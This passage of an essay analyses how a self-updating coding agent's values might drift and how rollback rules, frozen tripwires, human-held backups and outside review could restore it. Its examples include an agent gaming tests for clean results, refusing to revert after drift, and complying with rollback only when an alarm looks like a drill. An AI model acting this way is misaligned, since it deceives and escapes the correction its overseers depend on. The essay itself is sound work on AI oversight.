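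Slow drift gives the agent more time to revert. Suppose each update preserves 95% of the old value's remaining weight. After 19 updates the weight is 37.7%, just enough for the agent to choose to revert, and after 20 it's 35.8%, which is too little. At Cursor's pace, 19 updates take about four days. But if the agent can detect a change only when the old value has lost 30% of its weight, it can revert only from update 7 through update 19. An agent that checked itself every five updates would catch the drift in time, but one that checked every twenty would notice it at update 20, when it would no longer choose to undo it.

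Updates can also change how much the agent cares about reverting. Say it gives *r* points to keeping its commitment, whatever else is at stake. It then reverts when

10*w* + *r* > 6(1 − *w*).

With *r* = 3, the old value needs only 18.75% of the weight for the agent to revert, and it keeps that much for 32 updates instead of 19. But if the agent learns to dislike losing its skills and *r* falls to −4, the old value needs 62.5%. If *r* falls below −10, the agent won't revert even when the new value has no weight. CodeBot could pass every test of how much it cares about honest repairs and still refuse to revert, so developers would have to test its willingness to revert separately.

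Turner's agent might also limit how strongly each shard can become active. He suggests this for new situations that bring out the wrong shard, but it would help here too. If no new value could have more than 60% of the weight, the old one would keep at least 40%, and with *r* at zero or above the agent would always revert. But an update might also loosen the limit.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that both values influence the agent's decision. If the alarm sounds while the agent is surrounded by machines, its diamond shard may hardly be active. The agent could also be like the addict in *Value drift threat models*, who wants to stop and can't.

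### A rule that every update must preserve

Turner's other device is the rule that a drift alarm leads to rollback, which does not depend on the agent noticing anything. He calls the rule a "maintained update-invariant" because every update has to leave it in place.

An agent with a rule to revert when the alarm sounds can preserve that rule by adopting a changed version only if the new version has the rule too. If each later version does the same, the rule should last as long as the agent does. This requires each version to inherit the practice of checking its successor as well as the rule itself. A version that had lost only the practice would still revert if the alarm sounded, but it could adopt an update that removed the rule, because it would not check whether the update kept it.

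The alarm's threshold and reference version have to stay fixed too. Otherwise, each version of the agent could move the limit while still obeying the rule to stop at it.

An agent could check a changed copy by setting off a false alarm in the sandbox and seeing whether the copy restores its backup. No such check is perfect. If each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing the rule unnoticed, the chance that it survives 1,000 updates, or about seven months at Cursor's pace, is

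0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Treating damage to the precommitment rule as unrelated to damage to the agent's values is probably too optimistic. If the same weights hold both, a bad update could damage both at once, so the rule would be most likely to fail when the agent needed it.

### Keeping the rule in the weights

The simplest way to install such a rule is to train the agent to follow it, much as developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Refusals are a useful comparison because researchers have studied what happens to them during later training.

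In a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, self-training eroded models' safety even though nobody was trying to remove it, and further safety training repaired only part of the damage. A rule about reverting to an earlier version could be more fragile than a habit of refusing harmful requests. Such requests come up regularly, while an agent might go a year without a real alarm, so training would rarely strengthen the rule. Every reward for a new skill might also make the agent less willing to revert and lose that skill.

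A safeguard can also stop working while it is still in the weights. Han and colleagues found in 2026 that training against collusion made models less likely to collude at first, but collusion spread again, without any change to their weights, when the models saw its benefits.

Some trained-in behaviour does persist through further training. The hidden behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues gave their models in 2026 survived training that taught the models not to admit to them, but that training didn't reward the models for dropping the behaviours. A rule to revert might well survive training that doesn't target it, but the developers of an agent that learns from its users can't promise that its training won't. None of these researchers tested a rule about reverting, so the comparison is only suggestive.

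It's also unclear whether the rule would last longer in a bigger model. Turner's story relies on what an agent learns early shaping what it learns later. A commenter under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* suspected that this effect is large in small networks but fades as networks grow, because each update changes a larger network less. If so, teaching the rule early would protect the largest models less. The commenter was very unsure, and noted that larger networks usually get more data too, which might cancel out the difference.

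Developers could keep retraining the agent between updates to revert when an alarm is raised, using false alarms as practice. This should slow the erosion of this behavior, but the agent may learn to revert only when an alarm looks like practice.

### Putting the rule where learning can't reach it

Developers could instead put the rule in a component that training never changes, such as a small tripwire program that restores the backup. The rule then can't erode. One reader of *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* wanted to go further and let a self-improving AI change only its picture of the world, never its values. That would be a good solution if the two were separate, but in an ordinary network they share the same weights.

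A frozen component also depends on the inputs it gets from the rest of the agent. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* describes a hypothetical agent that, over many small changes, comes to think of human wellbeing mainly as brain chemistry. It behaves well until it can give the whole human race a pleasure drug. Freezing an instruction to promote wellbeing wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent's idea of wellbeing could change while the wording stayed the same.

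Precommitment also reduces flexibility. Suppose CodeBot's frozen alarm counts weakened tests, and CodeBot moves to a project that has no tests. The count will stay at zero however dishonest its work becomes. Developers can fix this if they can replace the alarm, but then the rule is only as firm as their commitment to it. Another reader of the same post argued that an AI can't be both fully general and immune to change, and that developers who removed all drift might be left with a narrow system.

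### Leaving it to people

The third possibility is to take the decision away from the agent. The developers keep the backups on servers the agent can't reach, and restore one when the alarm sounds. It no longer matters whether the old value has 40% of the weight or none. This is much like the Russian's arrangement, with an automatic program in place of the document and whoever can override the program in place of the wife.

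Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer's poem this is fairly easy, because Ulysses gives his orders before the song begins and the crew's ears are plugged with wax. Developers can't ignore their agent so completely, since its reports may help them find out what went wrong. But they could agree beforehand that nothing the agent says after an alarm is enough to cancel the rollback until someone has checked the claim independently.

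People at the company are also more likely than Homer's crew to want to stop at the island. The drifted version may be popular and profitable, and there will be some reason to treat every alarm as a special case. Alexander describes the same problem with a computer game he means to stop playing at midnight. At midnight he wants ten more minutes, at 12:10 he wants another ten, and he is still playing at sunrise. His remedy is to treat midnight as a choice between stopping now and probably playing all night. A company could likewise treat its first override as a decision about every later alarm. But this is still a resolution, and people at the company can drop it.

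A constraint on the company would have to involve somebody else. For example, an override might need a signature from an outside body that doesn't profit from the product. *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster's 2000 book on self-binding, discusses the similar idea that political constitutions protect a people from its own unwise decisions. It quotes Spinoza's example of the Persians, who worshipped their kings as gods but didn't let them repeal an established law.

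Outsiders may know too little about CodeBot to tell a false alarm from a real one, and they have less to lose if they block a good update. The company also has to give them real control. If its own engineers can still change the program that restores the backups, they can bypass the second signature.

### When the later values are better

Spinoza took his example from the Book of Daniel, where the unrepealable law does harm. The king's officials persuade him to decree that for thirty days anyone who prays to anybody but him will be thrown to the lions. Daniel prays as usual. The king spends the day looking for a way to save him, but he can't change the law, and he has Daniel thrown to the lions. Daniel survives only by a miracle. The king's later judgement was better than his earlier one, but his own decree kept him from acting on it.

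A precommitment lets the earlier self overrule the later one, so it's only as good as the earlier self. In Parfit's 1984 retelling of the Russian's story in *Reasons and Persons*, in a passage that Beck quotes, the young man calls his later self "corrupted", but that is his own opinion. If he had been the reactionary, and had signed a document to stop his older, kinder self from giving away the land, few people would want his wife to keep her promise. Beck's objection that one self has no right to bind another seems much stronger in that version.

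Verbeek's test for when to bind is whether the agent has reason to distrust its later judgement. Mark, who is 11, thinks girls are yucky but has noticed that slightly older boys become infatuated with them. He could vow now to avoid girls for ever. Verbeek thinks he shouldn't, because he has no such reason, and what's good for a boy of 11 isn't always good for one of 16. The Ulysses who walks past the bar does have a reason, since he may make a last-minute mistake.

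By this test, developers should bind an agent more firmly against changes from a suspect source. If CodeBot cares less about honest repairs after months of reward for clean results, its new opinion of honesty deserves little trust. If it has changed its mind after learning new facts, developers should be more willing to listen. The Russian is harder to judge, because he may be thinking clearly but also stands to keep a fortune if his new opinion prevails. Even with this test, developers still need a standard of legitimate change.

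Softer forms of binding are meant to leave room for improvement. One is a waiting period before a change in values can take effect. Waiting works well against a passing temptation. Ulysses, for example, will recover once he can no longer hear the Sirens. But a drifted agent will want the same thing next month, so waiting helps only if people use the time to investigate.

A rule can also have an expiry date, after which it lapses unless somebody renews it. If the agent decides whether to renew it, this has the same flaw as Gandhi's oath. If people decide, the agent may behave perfectly until the rule lapses. An expiry date also doesn't prevent harm before that date, as Daniel discovered well within the thirty days.

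Outside review is more promising, but it isn't always better than a rigid rule. Suppose the developers gain 10 points by rejecting a harmful change and lose 5 by rejecting an improvement. A rigid rule rejects everything that sets off the alarm. Reviewers judge correctly 80% of the time, and their delay subtracts half a point whenever they approve an improvement. The table shows the average gain per alarm, compared with accepting every change.

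| Share of alarms caused by improvements | Rigid rule | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.3 |

If most alarms are real, reviewers who are wrong one time in five do more harm than good. Review becomes the better choice once improvements cause more than about 36% of alarms. Developers won't know that share at first, so starting with the rigid rule would make sense, as would relaxing it if investigations keep finding that the rejected changes were good.

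Unlike the Russian, who couldn't easily have taken his land back from the peasants, they can reverse their decision. Before restoring the old CodeBot, they can save a checkpoint of the new one and keep it switched off. If they later conclude that the new version's values were better, they can bring it back and will have lost only the time in between.
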